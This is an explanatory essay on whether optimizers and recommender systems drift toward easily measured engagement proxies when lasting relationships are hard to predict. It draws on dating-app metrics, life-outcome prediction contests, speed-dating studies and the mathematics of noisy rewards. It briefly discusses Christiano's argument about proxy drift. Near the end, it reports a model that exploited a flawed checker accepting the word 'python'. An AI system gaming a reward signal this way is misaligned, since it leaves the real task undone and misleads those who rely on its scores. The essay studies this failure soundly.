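# What optimizers converge on when the intended outcome is hard to predict

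## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning systems, and the organisations that run them, work largely by selection. Someone chooses a quantity, tries many variants of a model or product, and keeps the ones that raise it. This works well when the quantity is what people want. Often it is only a stand-in, because what people want leaves no record, comes years later, or depends on too much to predict for a particular person. A lasting relationship has all three problems. The owners of a dating service may sincerely want their members to find lasting partners, but in the first hours after the service suggests a profile, it can record only a like, a reply or a return visit.

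Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system*, a public description updated in March 2025, explains how the service ranks profiles. The system scores each profile by how likely the user is to like it or start a conversation, then shows profiles in order of score. Meta lists three "significant predictions" behind the scores: whether two people will exchange messages, how long the user will look at the profile, and whether the user will like it. The list may be incomplete, but it does not include whether two people will go on a date or start a relationship.

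What does a system built under these conditions end up pursuing? Here, a system "pursues" whatever its choices in fact increase, and the word implies no wish or intention. A common worry is that such systems, and the people who build them, come to pursue the click instead of the relationship because the click is what they can predict. Testing that worry takes a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

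### Targets, proxies and objectives

The target outcome is the result people want from a system, whether or not anyone records it. Here, it is a relationship that lasts. A proxy is a recorded quantity that someone uses in place of the target outcome. The objective is the quantity that developers train or tune the system to increase, and it may be the target outcome, a proxy, or a blend of several things. An optimizer is any process that selects for a higher objective. Examples include a training algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, a ranking system that puts the highest-scoring profile first, and a product team that tests two versions of an app and ships the one that scores higher. Engagement is recorded use of a service, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

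Most of these terms apply together in a case at Tinder. Spencer Rascoff, who became the app's chief executive in July 2025, asked employees what success looked like. Many had no answer, and those who did often named quarterly profit targets, according to Umoh (2026), in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*. Rascoff gave them a shared metric called "sparks", which counts chats in which two matched people go back and forth at least six times. The company's analysis of millions of messages suggested that chats of this length more often led to flirting and plans to meet, though these are still far from a lasting relationship.

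Match Group, Tinder's parent company, describes the metric in more than one way. In the headline of *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026), it calls the metric a measure of engagement, but in the text it cites the same 4% rise as a sign of better "real-world outcomes". On its earnings call, it described Sparks as "a strong proxy for real connection". All of these descriptions can be true. Six exchanges are recorded use of the app, and they are also a proxy for something the app cannot record. Once teams build features to raise the count, it is also their objective.

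Engagement also covers several measures, which can move in opposite directions. Umoh reports that matches rose 14% over a year and more users reached the spark threshold, while daily active users fell 4% in the second quarter of 2026. Such measures can diverge in dating because the user's task is often to find a suitable match quickly and leave the market, as *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a survey of research on recommender systems, points out. A member who stops opening the app may have found a partner or given up, and the count of return visits falls by the same amount either way.

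### R² and the predictive ceiling

R² is the share of an outcome's variance that a set of predictions accounts for. Take five people and suppose, to keep things simple, that they are the whole membership of a tiny dating service. Their next relationships last 3, 15, 11, 14 and 17 months, which averages to 12. At sign-up the last three said that they wanted something long-term and the first two said that they did not. With no information about anyone, the best guess is 12 months for everybody. With the sign-up answers, the best guess is each group's own average, 9 months for the first two people and 14 for the rest. ("Best" here means having the smallest total squared error.)

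| Person | Wants long-term? | Months | Squared error, guessing 12 | Group average | Squared error, guessing group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 3 | 81 | 9 | 36 |
| B | No | 15 | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| C | Yes | 11 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| D | Yes | 14 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| E | Yes | 17 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Total | | | 120 | | 90 |

The sign-up answers cut the total squared error from 120 to 90, so R² = 1 − 90/120 = 0.25. They improve the predictions overall but make the guess for B worse, moving it from 12 to 9 when the truth is 15. Perfect predictions would score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* that a model can also score below 0 when researchers train it on one set of people and test it on another. The median score across the 484 life outcomes in that paper was 0.03, so 0.25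 is high by comparison.

The same arithmetic holds in general. Let Y be the outcome and X everything on record about a person beforehand. E[Y|X] is then the average outcome among people whose records are identical, and the variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

The first part is the spread between the group averages. The second is the spread among people within each group, averaged over groups. Dividing the totals for the five members by five gives 24 = 6 + 18.

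*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to separate two sources of error. The group average E[Y|X] is the prediction that minimizes squared error. The within-group part, E[Var(Y|X)], is irreducible error, which no method can remove because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the people in a group. Any error beyond that is learning error, the squared gap between a model's predictions and the true group averages. More training examples or a better algorithm can shrink learning error. Irreducible error changes only if the task does, for instance by recording more about each person or predicting a different outcome.

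The predictive ceiling is the best R² any method could reach from a given set of data:

Ceiling = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

For the five members, the highest achievable R² is 6/24, or 0.25, and the group averages already reach it. A cruder method that scored 0.20 would have achieved 80% of the possible reduction in error. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes this ratio of achieved to achievable error reduction as a measure of a model's completeness. It is a useful correction to R² alone because a score of 0.20 indicates poor data if the ceiling is 0.25, but a poor model if the ceiling is 0.90.

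A ceiling depends on the data used for prediction. Yan and Rahal (2024) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome that is hard to predict from today's features may become easy to predict once better features are available. They use "predictive ceiling" for a stricter limit, the accuracy possible with perfect features, measurements and model, and argue that nobody can know how far away that limit is. Researchers can only estimate even the more modest ceiling used here. The accuracy of the best model found so far is a lower bound on it, since a better model may exist.

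Lundberg and colleagues' interviews with 40 families suggest which errors better data could remove. One girl's grades collapsed after her father died, but he died after the survey had collected its last predictors, so no improvement to the earlier questionnaires would have caught that. Another girl had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. A more detailed question might have helped in her case.

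### Unmeasured, delayed, unpredictable

People tend to call an outcome like a lasting relationship "hard to measure", but the phrase does not distinguish between three properties that can each occur without the others.

An outcome is unmeasured if nobody records it. Suppose two members have used the app's chat to agree on a café and a time to meet tomorrow evening. We can guess fairly safely that both will turn up, and by tomorrow night the outcome will be settled, but the company will have no record of it because the meeting happens off the app. A company can measure such an outcome by asking the people involved. Hinge's *What is We Met* describes a feature of the dating app that, a few days after two people exchange phone numbers, asks whether they went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again.

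The final payment on a ten-year government bond is delayed, but it is easy to predict and measure. The buyer knows the amount and date on the day of purchase, and a bank will record the payment to the cent.

The only difficulty with a coin toss is predicting it. Anyone can record the result a second later, but ordinary data can't predict it better than chance. Human lifespan is a more realistic example, though the outcome takes much longer to observe. Death records are exact, yet the best algorithm in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reached an R² of only 0.013 from core sociodemographic facts.

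Whether a relationship lasts is not measured by default, takes a long time to observe, and, as far as anyone has shown, is hard to predict for a given couple. A service can ask couples whether they are still together and wait long enough to find out, but the answers won't tell it much about the next couple. Outcomes further in the future are also harder to predict, because there is more time for events that no earlier record could contain. Yan and Rahal give the example of a person's vote, which is easier to predict for the next election than for the one three elections from now. Predictability also depends on how the outcome is defined. They observe that "whether somebody will have a child" and "when" carry different amounts of irreducible error, and the same is presumably true of whether a couple is together after a year and how long the couple will last.

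### Easy to measure and easy to predict

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern 1997, quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*). In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways people can optimize a useful metric until further optimization is useless or harmful.

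The best-known application of this thought to machine learning is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first part contrasts two tasks. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which work, or can build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Both techniques work for any goal that people can measure easily "over short time periods". Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes for, has to understand the problem. Trial and error cannot produce that help, because no feedback shows which answers are good. Christiano lists further pairs, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life.

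The easily measured goal in each pair already has the advantage. Christiano argues that machine learning increases this advantage because it lets people try an enormous number of strategies and search vast spaces of possible actions, and that it adds to institutional habits that already favour measurable goals. People will build proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies will diverge from it. In dating, for example, methods for finding an opening line likely to get a reply improve much faster than methods for helping someone choose a partner well.

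The argument is based on how search works, not on data, and it drew objections. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that the resulting situation would be stable, because he expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to improve alignment further and to undo things like click maximization on Facebook. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His claim is about the direction of a pressure, which people can counteract if they notice it.

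It is also a claim about measurement rather than prediction. "Easily measured over short time periods" covers whether a record of the result exists and how soon. It doesn't cover whether anyone could have predicted the result for a given person, and trial and error can often work without such predictions. Suppose a service tries two ways of suggesting partners, and three years later 10% of the pairs from the first and 12% of the pairs from the second are still together. Knowing which version a pair met through barely helps predict that pair's future, with an R² of about 0.001. But with 10,000 pairs in each group, the two-point gap is more than four times its standard error. A company willing to wait three years and ask its former members could choose the better version with some confidence, even though it could predict almost nothing about which couples would last.

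Prediction does matter for the other technique in Christiano's example, the model of Bob. To pick the right partner for one member, and not just a better procedure for everyone, a service needs records that distinguish that member's prospects with one candidate from those with another. A low ceiling on predictability directly limits this tailoring. That limit doesn't by itself mean the optimizer will turn to some other goal, though people who make the common claim that it will drift usually don't argue for that step.

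### Where drift could enter

Drift is a shift in what an optimizer pursues, from the target outcome to a proxy that is easier to predict. It could enter in five places, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, if a company picks a convenient metric, that doesn't show that its training algorithm would have drifted from the target outcome by itself.

- The training signal. A model that learns from records of which couples lasted receives examples that are mostly noise from its point of view, since couples with identical records end differently. It might learn little, or it might learn something other than what its developers intended.
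- A mixed objective. Many services rank by a weighted sum, say of the predicted chance of a reply and the predicted chance of a relationship. Designers could give the relationship a generous weight and still find that replies settle most of the order.
- The designers' choice of target. A team that must show results this quarter may train on replies because its model of replies scores well and its model of relationships does not.
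- A surrogate, meaning an early measurement that people use to estimate an effect on a later outcome. Tinder's six exchanges become one as soon as someone reads a rise in sparks as a rise in relationships, and the link may not survive a feature built to lengthen conversations.
- Changes in the people served. Members learn which photographs and opening lines get a response, and the ranking decides whom they meet in the first place. If their behaviour grows more uniform as a result, the service's predictions will improve even though its matches have not.

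## How well life outcomes and relationships can be predicted

To test directly whether lasting relationships are predictable, researchers would have to question people before they meet and then follow the couples that form. When Joel, Eastwick and Finkel wrote *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* in 2017, they knew of no study that had done this. The existing evidence is less direct and comes from contests to predict other life outcomes, from speed-daters, and from couples who were already together when researchers recruited them.

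### From six outcomes to 484

The Fragile Families Challenge was a contest to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9, and the study had added home visits, vocabulary tests, and interviews with teachers and the children themselves. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that this produced 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. The outcomes came from data collected when the children were 15, which no outside researcher had seen. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and invited anyone to predict the other half. Teams could use any method, but they could not tune their models to the final test answers.

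None of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions predicted any outcome very accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for the family's material hardship, which covers things like hunger and unpaid bills. It was about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: the child's grit, eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training.

For comparison, the organisers fitted an ordinary regression with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others.

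For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the real answers. Teams with very different methods made their largest errors on the same families, typically those far from the average, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades. Averaging the entries barely improved accuracy, as one would expect if they all lacked the same information.

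Six outcomes is a small sample, and the organisers might have happened to pick hard ones. Cantrell and colleagues tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 in the same study, fitting up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was the 0.03 mentioned earlier, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A specialist working on a single outcome might do better than their automatic procedure, but the procedure scored about as well as the contest winners on the five outcomes that both projects covered.

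Complex models predicted outcomes barely better than a very simple model, a regression on one variable that the software picked for its correlation with the outcome. The median gain, called skill, was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06. Several outcomes in the full results are about relationships, and they appear here beside a few others.

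| Outcome when the child is 15 | R², complex model | R², one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Child's parents are married to each other | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child's parents live together unmarried | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Caregiver is married to a new partner | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Caregiver lives with a new partner unmarried | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Teenager has ever dated | 0.03 | 0.03 |

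The outcomes with the highest scores are mostly things that persist. Height is one of them, since tall nine-year-olds tend to become tall fifteen-year-olds. The complex model scored 0.62 for height, nearly double the score of the simple model, which used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the simple model, it also scored 0.62, so the thousands of other variables added little.

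The 0.63 for marriage is weak evidence that lasting relationships are predictable, because a forecaster can score that high just by knowing who is already married. Suppose that 30 of 100 couples are married when their child is 9, that 24 of those 30 are still married six years later, and that none of the other 70 marry. A forecaster who knows only who was married at the start can give each of the 30 an 80% chance and everyone else zero, which earns an R² of 0.74. But these predictions don't distinguish the six marriages that end from the 24 that last, so their R² among the 30 married couples alone is 0.

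The rows about new partners are closer to the problem a dating service faces, because some of those relationships began after the last interview the models could use. The scores in those rows are 0.15 and 0.05, and part of the 0.15 probably comes from remarriages that had already happened by age 9.

### Predicting who will have a child

A Dutch contest offered researchers far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from government registers and covered the incomes, jobs, homes and family ties of about six million people, in many cases back to the mid-1990s. The other came from a survey panel with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it also covered their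 health, values, relationships and whether they intended to have children.

The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of the people who had a child whom the model picked out. Precision is the share of the people it picked out who did have a child. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score equals 1 for perfect predictions and falls towards 0 if a model finds few of the new parents or if few of the people it picks out have a child. The best register model scored 0.59. Among 1,000 people, of whom 150 go on to have a child, it would pick out about 175. Of these, 96 would have a child and 79 would not, and the model would miss the other 54 new parents. The best survey model scored 0.76. Of the people it picked out, 91% had a child, but it also missed about a third of the new parents.

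F1 is easy to misread because it depends on how common the outcome is and where a team sets the cut-off for a "yes". The best entries scored three times as high as a simple demographic model, which got 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey. But that model did worse than predicting "yes" for everyone, which would have scored about 0.26 and 0.36. A stronger baseline, which used only people's own answers about whether and when they meant to have a child, scored 0.64 on the survey, and only 38% of the submitted survey models beat it.

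The two headline scores are not comparable, since 22% of the survey sample had a child and only 15% of the register population did. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's 0.59. They also tested both models on the same people, and the survey model's predictions had the smaller squared error.

They then asked how well anyone could predict births if the biology of reproduction were the only source of uncertainty. They built a simulated population from the ages, partnership status and intentions of real survey respondents. In the simulation, everyone who has a partner and intends to have a child within three years starts trying at once and keeps trying. The program uses medical estimates to draw at random how fertile each person is, when they conceive and whether the pregnancy survives. The only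 other people who have children are a few to whom the program assigns a contraceptive failure. A regression then predicts the simulated births from age, partnership and intention. Apart from these three factors, only luck affects births in the simulation, so luck accounts for all the remaining error.

The best possible F1 depends on the share of births that come from contraceptive failure. At 1%, it is 0.94 for a population like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. At 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, the figures drop to 0.86 and 0.88.

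These ceilings are more generous than the kind defined earlier, because they assume that the forecaster knows everyone's plans, that plans never change and that couples never separate. Real people change their minds, separate and fall ill, so the ceiling for the data the contestants had must be lower, though nobody knows by how much. The ceilings could also be too low, because some of the variation that the simulation treats as luck might be predictable from genetic or medical records.

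### Why the scores are low

Lundberg and colleagues' split between irreducible error and learning error gives two places to look, and the contests provide evidence on both.

Some irreducible error comes from events after the last measurement, such as the father's death in Lundberg and colleagues' interviews. The Dutch simulation quantifies one kind of chance, which is how long couples take to conceive. Two couples with the same age, health and plans can start trying in the same month, and one has a baby within a year while the other still has none at the end of the three years. Chance must also enter through jobs, illness and meeting a partner, but Sivak and colleagues could not simulate those.

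Missing variables are another source of irreducible error. The registers contained decades of records on the whole population, but predictions based on them were less accurate than predictions from a survey with 987 training cases, which had asked respondents whether they wanted a child. When the organisers retrained two of the survey models without the intention questions, performance dropped substantially, which suggests that people know things about their own futures that administrative records don't contain.

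Measurement error also lowers scores. If a fifth of the variance in a recorded outcome is random recording error, even someone who knows every true value can't get an R² above 0.8. Cantrell and colleagues' models reached an R² of 0.59 for teenagers' body mass index when an interviewer measured it, and 0.42 when teenagers reported it themselves. This suggests an effect of measurement error, but the comparison isn't clean because interviewers visited only some of the homes. Combining several questions into one scale averages out some of this noise, and scales did have a higher median R² than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02). Errors in the predictors also make predictions worse, as with the girl whose survey answer understated the trouble with her mother.

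Small samples cause learning error. The Fragile Families contestants had nearly 13,000 variables but only about 2,100 families to learn from, which makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. The Dutch registers had four million people available for training, and training on more than about 100,000 of them improved predictions only marginally. The survey model improved more slowly after about 1,000 people, but the organisers could train it on at most 1,688, so this result is little guide to what a survey of 100,000 people could achieve.

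### Would better data or newer models help?

These results do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, and the contest organisers do not claim that they do. Salganik and colleagues describe their result as evidence about one setting: six outcomes, one study's variables, and one group of families. Their contestants had to predict outcomes six years ahead, while a welfare agency may need to predict only weeks or months ahead. Salganik is also an author of all three projects, although outside teams built the models in the two contests.

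There is decent evidence that better data would raise the scores. Adding a single question about intentions raised the Dutch survey models' scores most of the way to their best result. Combining data sources also helped. Among survey respondents with register predictions, the best survey model scored 0.63 alone and 0.68 when it could also use the register model's prediction. The best scores are still below the simulated ceilings, so there is room for improvement, but part of the gap is due to chance that the simulation left out.

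The evidence that better models would help is weaker. Two teams using register data tried methods designed for long personal histories. One trained a transformer on sequences of life events, and the other gave a large language model those histories as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an older technique that combines many decision trees. Combining the leading entries did not help either, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

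The Dutch contest closed in October 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Cantrell and colleagues published in October 2026 but used only standard methods that predate the recent advances. They suggest that TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from many kinds of data table, might do better, but they call its performance on their task an open question. A stronger model might well find more in a long employment history or the text of an interview, but it could not find an event that came after the interview or an intention that nobody had asked about. On present evidence, recording more of the right things looks more likely to improve predictions than changing the algorithm.

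Scores in practice could also be lower than in these tests. The families in Cantrell and colleagues' data all had children of about the same age, and the models learned from some families to predict outcomes for others at the same point in time. A deployed system learns from past cases to predict future ones, and the patterns may have changed in the meantime.

### Choosy, popular, or suited to each other

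A dating service has an extra difficulty because it has to predict outcomes for pairs of people. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel studied 163 students at speed-dating events in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One to two weeks beforehand, the students filled in a half-hour questionnaire about their personality, values, attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner. They then had about twelve four-minute dates each, and after each one rated how much they liked the other person, how attracted they were, and how likely they were to say yes to them.

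Each of these ratings splits into parts:

Rating of person j by person i = overall average + choosiness of i + popularity of j + pair-specific part

Choosiness is how far a person's ratings of everyone lie above or below the average. Popularity is how far the ratings that a person receives do. The pair-specific part is whatever is left over. Imagine two women who each date the same two men:

| | Carl | Dan | Her average |
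|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's rating | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Beth's rating | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| His average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The overall average rating is 6. Beth is choosy and rates men one point below that on average, and Dan is unpopular and receives one point less than average, so her expected rating of Dan is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. She gives him a 5, so the pair-specific part is +1. Her expected rating of Carl is 6, and she also gives him a 5, so the pair-specific part is −1. Ann rates Carl four points higher than Dan, while Beth rates them the same, and Carl's general popularity can't explain that difference.

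In the real ratings, the pair-specific part was the largest of the three. Joel and colleagues then tried to predict each part with random forests, a method that averages thousands of decision trees and can detect combinations of traits that nobody specified in advance. The table shows the share of variance the forests could account for.

| Part of the rating | From questionnaires before the event | From impressions just after the dates |
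|---|---|---|
| Choosiness | 4–18% | 72–83% |
| Popularity | 7–27% | 92–94% |
| Pair-specific part | about 0% | 16–29% |

The low ends of the first two ranges come from the study's hardest test, in which models trained on the 2005 students had to predict the 2007 students. The correlations there were 0.19 for choosiness and 0.26 for popularity, which square to about 4% and 7%. For the pair-specific part, they were −0.06 for men's ratings and 0.02 for women's. The models found that people who rated themselves as attractive tended to be more popular, and that people who expected to be selective tended to be so. But even with both people's answers to the whole questionnaire, the models could not predict whether those two would especially like each other.

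The right-hand column is hardly a forecast, because the students recorded those impressions at the same time as the ratings, and the best predictor, a feeling of chemistry, is close to the thing being predicted. The column is useful as a check that the pair-specific ratings were not just noise and that random forests could find a signal in them. Joel and colleagues also generated artificial ratings from combinations of two people's traits, and the method recovered those combinations.

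The questionnaires may have failed because they left out the traits that matter. Or compatibility may depend on a great many tiny interactions between traits, which would take many thousands of daters to detect. It may also arise only during the conversation itself, in which case no questionnaire given beforehand could capture it. Joel and colleagues lean towards the last explanation, but data from 350 students can't rule out the other two. The students were also nearly all about the same age. In a more varied group, a model could presumably predict that 20-year-olds will prefer one another to 40-year-olds, and it might find similar sorting by religion or social background.

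A matching service that uses this formula ranks candidates for a member by comparing their scores. The member's own choosiness adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect the order. If the predicted pair-specific part is zero for everybody, only popularity affects the order, and all members with the same pool of candidates get the same ranking. A matcher trained on data like these therefore learns which candidates are popular but not which ones suit a particular member. Adding each candidate's predicted interest in the member would still give every member the same ranking, because the only new difference between candidates would be how choosy they are, and that doesn't depend on the member.

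This may still save members from a string of dates with people whom almost nobody likes. But customers usually pay a matchmaker for the part that these models couldn't predict at all. Unlike the study, dating apps have records of whom each member has liked and rejected, which might reveal something about individual taste.

### Happiness now and change later

Liking someone after four minutes is very different from having a lasting relationship with them, and pairs who feel no special attraction at first might still do well together. The largest source on what happens later is *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 43 studies from 29 laboratories. The studies followed 11,196 couples for 14 months on average. The main outcome was how satisfied each person was with the relationship.

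People's judgments about their relationship at the start of a study, such as how committed they thought their partner was and how appreciative they felt, accounted for up to 45% of the variance in satisfaction at that time and up to 18% at the end of the study. Facts about the individuals, such as depression or anxiety about attachment, accounted for up to 21% at the start and up to 12% at the end. Neither these facts nor anything the partner reported improved the predictions once the models included the person's own judgments about the relationship.

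The 45% needs the same caution as the feeling of chemistry after a speed date, since one person supplied both the predictors and the outcome at the same sitting. The most telling result is that no combination of the measures could usefully predict whose satisfaction would rise and whose would fall. The marriages in the Fragile Families data show the same pattern. A model can predict with some success that people will stay as they are, but it can barely predict who will change.

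A dating service would find prediction harder than the 18% suggests. The strongest predictors are judgments about an existing relationship, which two people who have not met can't make. The service could in principle measure individual traits in advance, but the couples in these studies had already chosen each other and stayed together long enough to enrol, so they are poor evidence about two strangers. The studies also predict satisfaction, while the service needs to predict whether a couple will stay together. The two are related, but some contented couples separate and some unhappy ones don't.

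### Simulating the first conversation

If the useful information appears only once two people talk, a service might try to simulate the conversation, and several groups have done this with language models. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) gave a model descriptions of real speed-daters, had it act out their dates, and asked it to judge the result. With only the information available before the dates, this method predicted matches with an F1 of 0.67, against 0.66 for an ordinary logistic regression. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random matching pair above a random non-matching one, was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for the regression and 0.50 for random guessing.

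Shang and colleagues also tested their method on a divorce dataset, where it reached an AUC of 0.92 and logistic regression reached 1.00. A perfect score is far higher than any other result in this field, probably because the questionnaire described marriages that had already failed. If so, the result doesn't show how well divorce can be predicted in advance.

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reported a larger test, using recorded video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other. These were ordinary conversations, not dates. The researchers built a language-model "twin" of each of the 710 people in 355 pairs, using their questionnaire answers and excerpts from their other calls. They then had each pair's twins talk to each other, and compared how much the twins liked each other with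 the ratings the real people gave after their call.

The twins' ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.277. A regression on the questionnaires alone did worse, at 0.242, and one that also used each person's rating history did better, at 0.330. Squaring these correlations gives roughly 8%, 6% and 11% of the variance. The rating history was mainly how much a person had liked previous partners and how much those partners had liked them, so it again measured choosiness and popularity, estimated from one to three earlier calls.

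The simulation was not the main weakness, since the same model's ratings correlated with the real ones at only 0.321 even when it read a transcript of the real call. Making the twins talk more like their owners did not improve the predictions, and in a second round of tests it made them worse, partly because those twins kept repeating whole sentences. In a pilot on negotiations, however, the correlation fell from 0.523 with real transcripts to 0.159 with simulated ones, so the result for friendly conversation may not carry over to other kinds of meeting.

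The twins did contain some information that the history lacked. After Ye and colleagues removed what the history-based regression could predict, a correlation of 0.156 remained. They also trained a small model to combine a twin's answers after the call with its owner's questionnaire and rating history, which reached 0.378, above the 0.330 baseline. This second result was exploratory, and some of the gain came from making better use of the history. The combined model improved on the baseline by 0.059 with the twins' answers and by 0.022 without them.

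The design does not establish that a machine can predict who suits whom before they meet. The main outcome was the average of two people's ratings, which depends on how choosy and popular each person is as well as on anything specific to the pair, and a few past calls measure choosiness and popularity only crudely. The signal from a twin might reflect only that its owner is good company. Ye and colleagues showed that the signal disappears when the model reads another pair's conversation, but that pair consists of different people, so this control can't separate the effects of the individuals from the effect of their match. The twins were also asked which of the two people liked the other more, a question closer to individual judgment. Without access to past ratings, they were right in 53–54% of pairs, which is not clearly better than chance.

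## What a system learns when trained on the unpredictable outcome itself

Suppose a dating service trains its models only on whether couples last, not on replies or return visits. Lasting relationships are hard to predict, so most of the variation in the training data will look like noise. The mathematics of standard training methods doesn't support the simplest form of the drift claim, which is that a model trained this way will turn to something easier to predict, such as engagement. Experiments on language models mostly don't support it either, though they show other ways training can go wrong.

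### Predictions bunch near the average

Many models learn by minimizing squared error. The prediction that minimizes this error is E[Y|X], the average outcome among people with the same record. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the learner ends up predicting this average, however noisy the outcome is.

If the records contain little information about the outcome, these averages are all similar. The standard deviation of the best predictions is √R² times that of the outcome. Suppose relationships last 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 20 months, and that R² is 0.03, the median in the study of 484 life outcomes. The predictions then have a standard deviation of about 3.5 months. Most fall between 20 and 28 months, although many relationships last only weeks and others last years.

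Such a model isn't much use for telling couples apart, but it is still trained to predict how long a relationship will last. Replies can affect its predictions only as part of X. If people who reply quickly tend to have longer relationships, the model will use replies as evidence. If replies add no information about the relationship's length beyond the rest of X, the best model ignores them, however easy they are to predict.

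### Noise slows learning but doesn't redirect it

A matching service also has to act on its predictions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|X) of taking each action a, such as showing a particular profile, for a person with record X. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises the average reward r:

∇J = E[r ∇log π(a|X)]

In practice, the method tries actions and makes each one more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Suppose the reward also contains noise ε, which averages zero for every combination of record and action. The noise adds the term E[ε ∇log π(a|X)] to the expected gradient. This term is zero because, on average, the noise raises each action's probability as much as it lowers it, so the expected direction of learning stays the same. Individual updates vary more, but averaging over more cases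 reduces this variation.

For example, suppose a service has two ways of introducing people, which succeed 55% and 50% of the time, and starts by using each for half its members. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the better method. If the service subtracts the average success rate from each reward, as is common, each case pushes the parameter by about 0.25 in one direction or the other. These pushes average only 0.0125 towards the better method, a twentieth of the size of a single push. Averaged over 10,000 cases, the noise shrinks to about 0.0025, a fifth of that 0.0125 signal.

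Recording errors have a similar effect if they are random. Suppose the service records a fraction ρ⁺ of failed couples as lasting and a fraction ρ⁻ of lasting couples as failed. The recorded difference between any two actions is then the true difference multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With error rates of 10% and 20%, a five-point advantage shrinks to 3.5 points but still favours the same action.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors in language-model training, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of maths questions, a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all marks were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. The formula does not explain every result, since a different model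 collapsed with only 30% of marks reversed.

Errors that a system can learn to cause are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker. A dating service would have the same problem if it counted a couple as lasting whenever both members stopped using the app. A policy that made people give up in frustration would score well, and with more data the system would only learn to frustrate people more reliably.

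### A large effect with a tiny R²

An outcome can be nearly impossible to predict and still easy to influence, because prediction depends on how E[Y|X] differs between people, while choosing an action depends on how E[Y|X,a] changes with the action a for the same person.

Suppose an action raises everyone's chance of success from 50% to 55%, and a service takes it for a random half of its members. The two group averages each lie 2.5 points from the overall average of 52.5%, so the action accounts for 0.025² = 0.000625 of the variance. The total variance is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249, which gives an R² of about 0.0025. If the service takes the action for a million members, it can expect 50,000 more successes, but someone who judged the action by its R² would probably dismiss it.

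The reverse can also happen. Suppose that, whatever the service does, members who say they want something long-term succeed 70% of the time and the rest 30% of the time.

| | Success rates in the two halves | R² | Gain from a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's action | 50% without it, 55% with it | 0.0025 | 50,000 successes |
| What members say they want | 30% and 70% | 0.16 | None |

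What members say they want predicts success far better than the action taken for them does, but it doesn't help in choosing that action.

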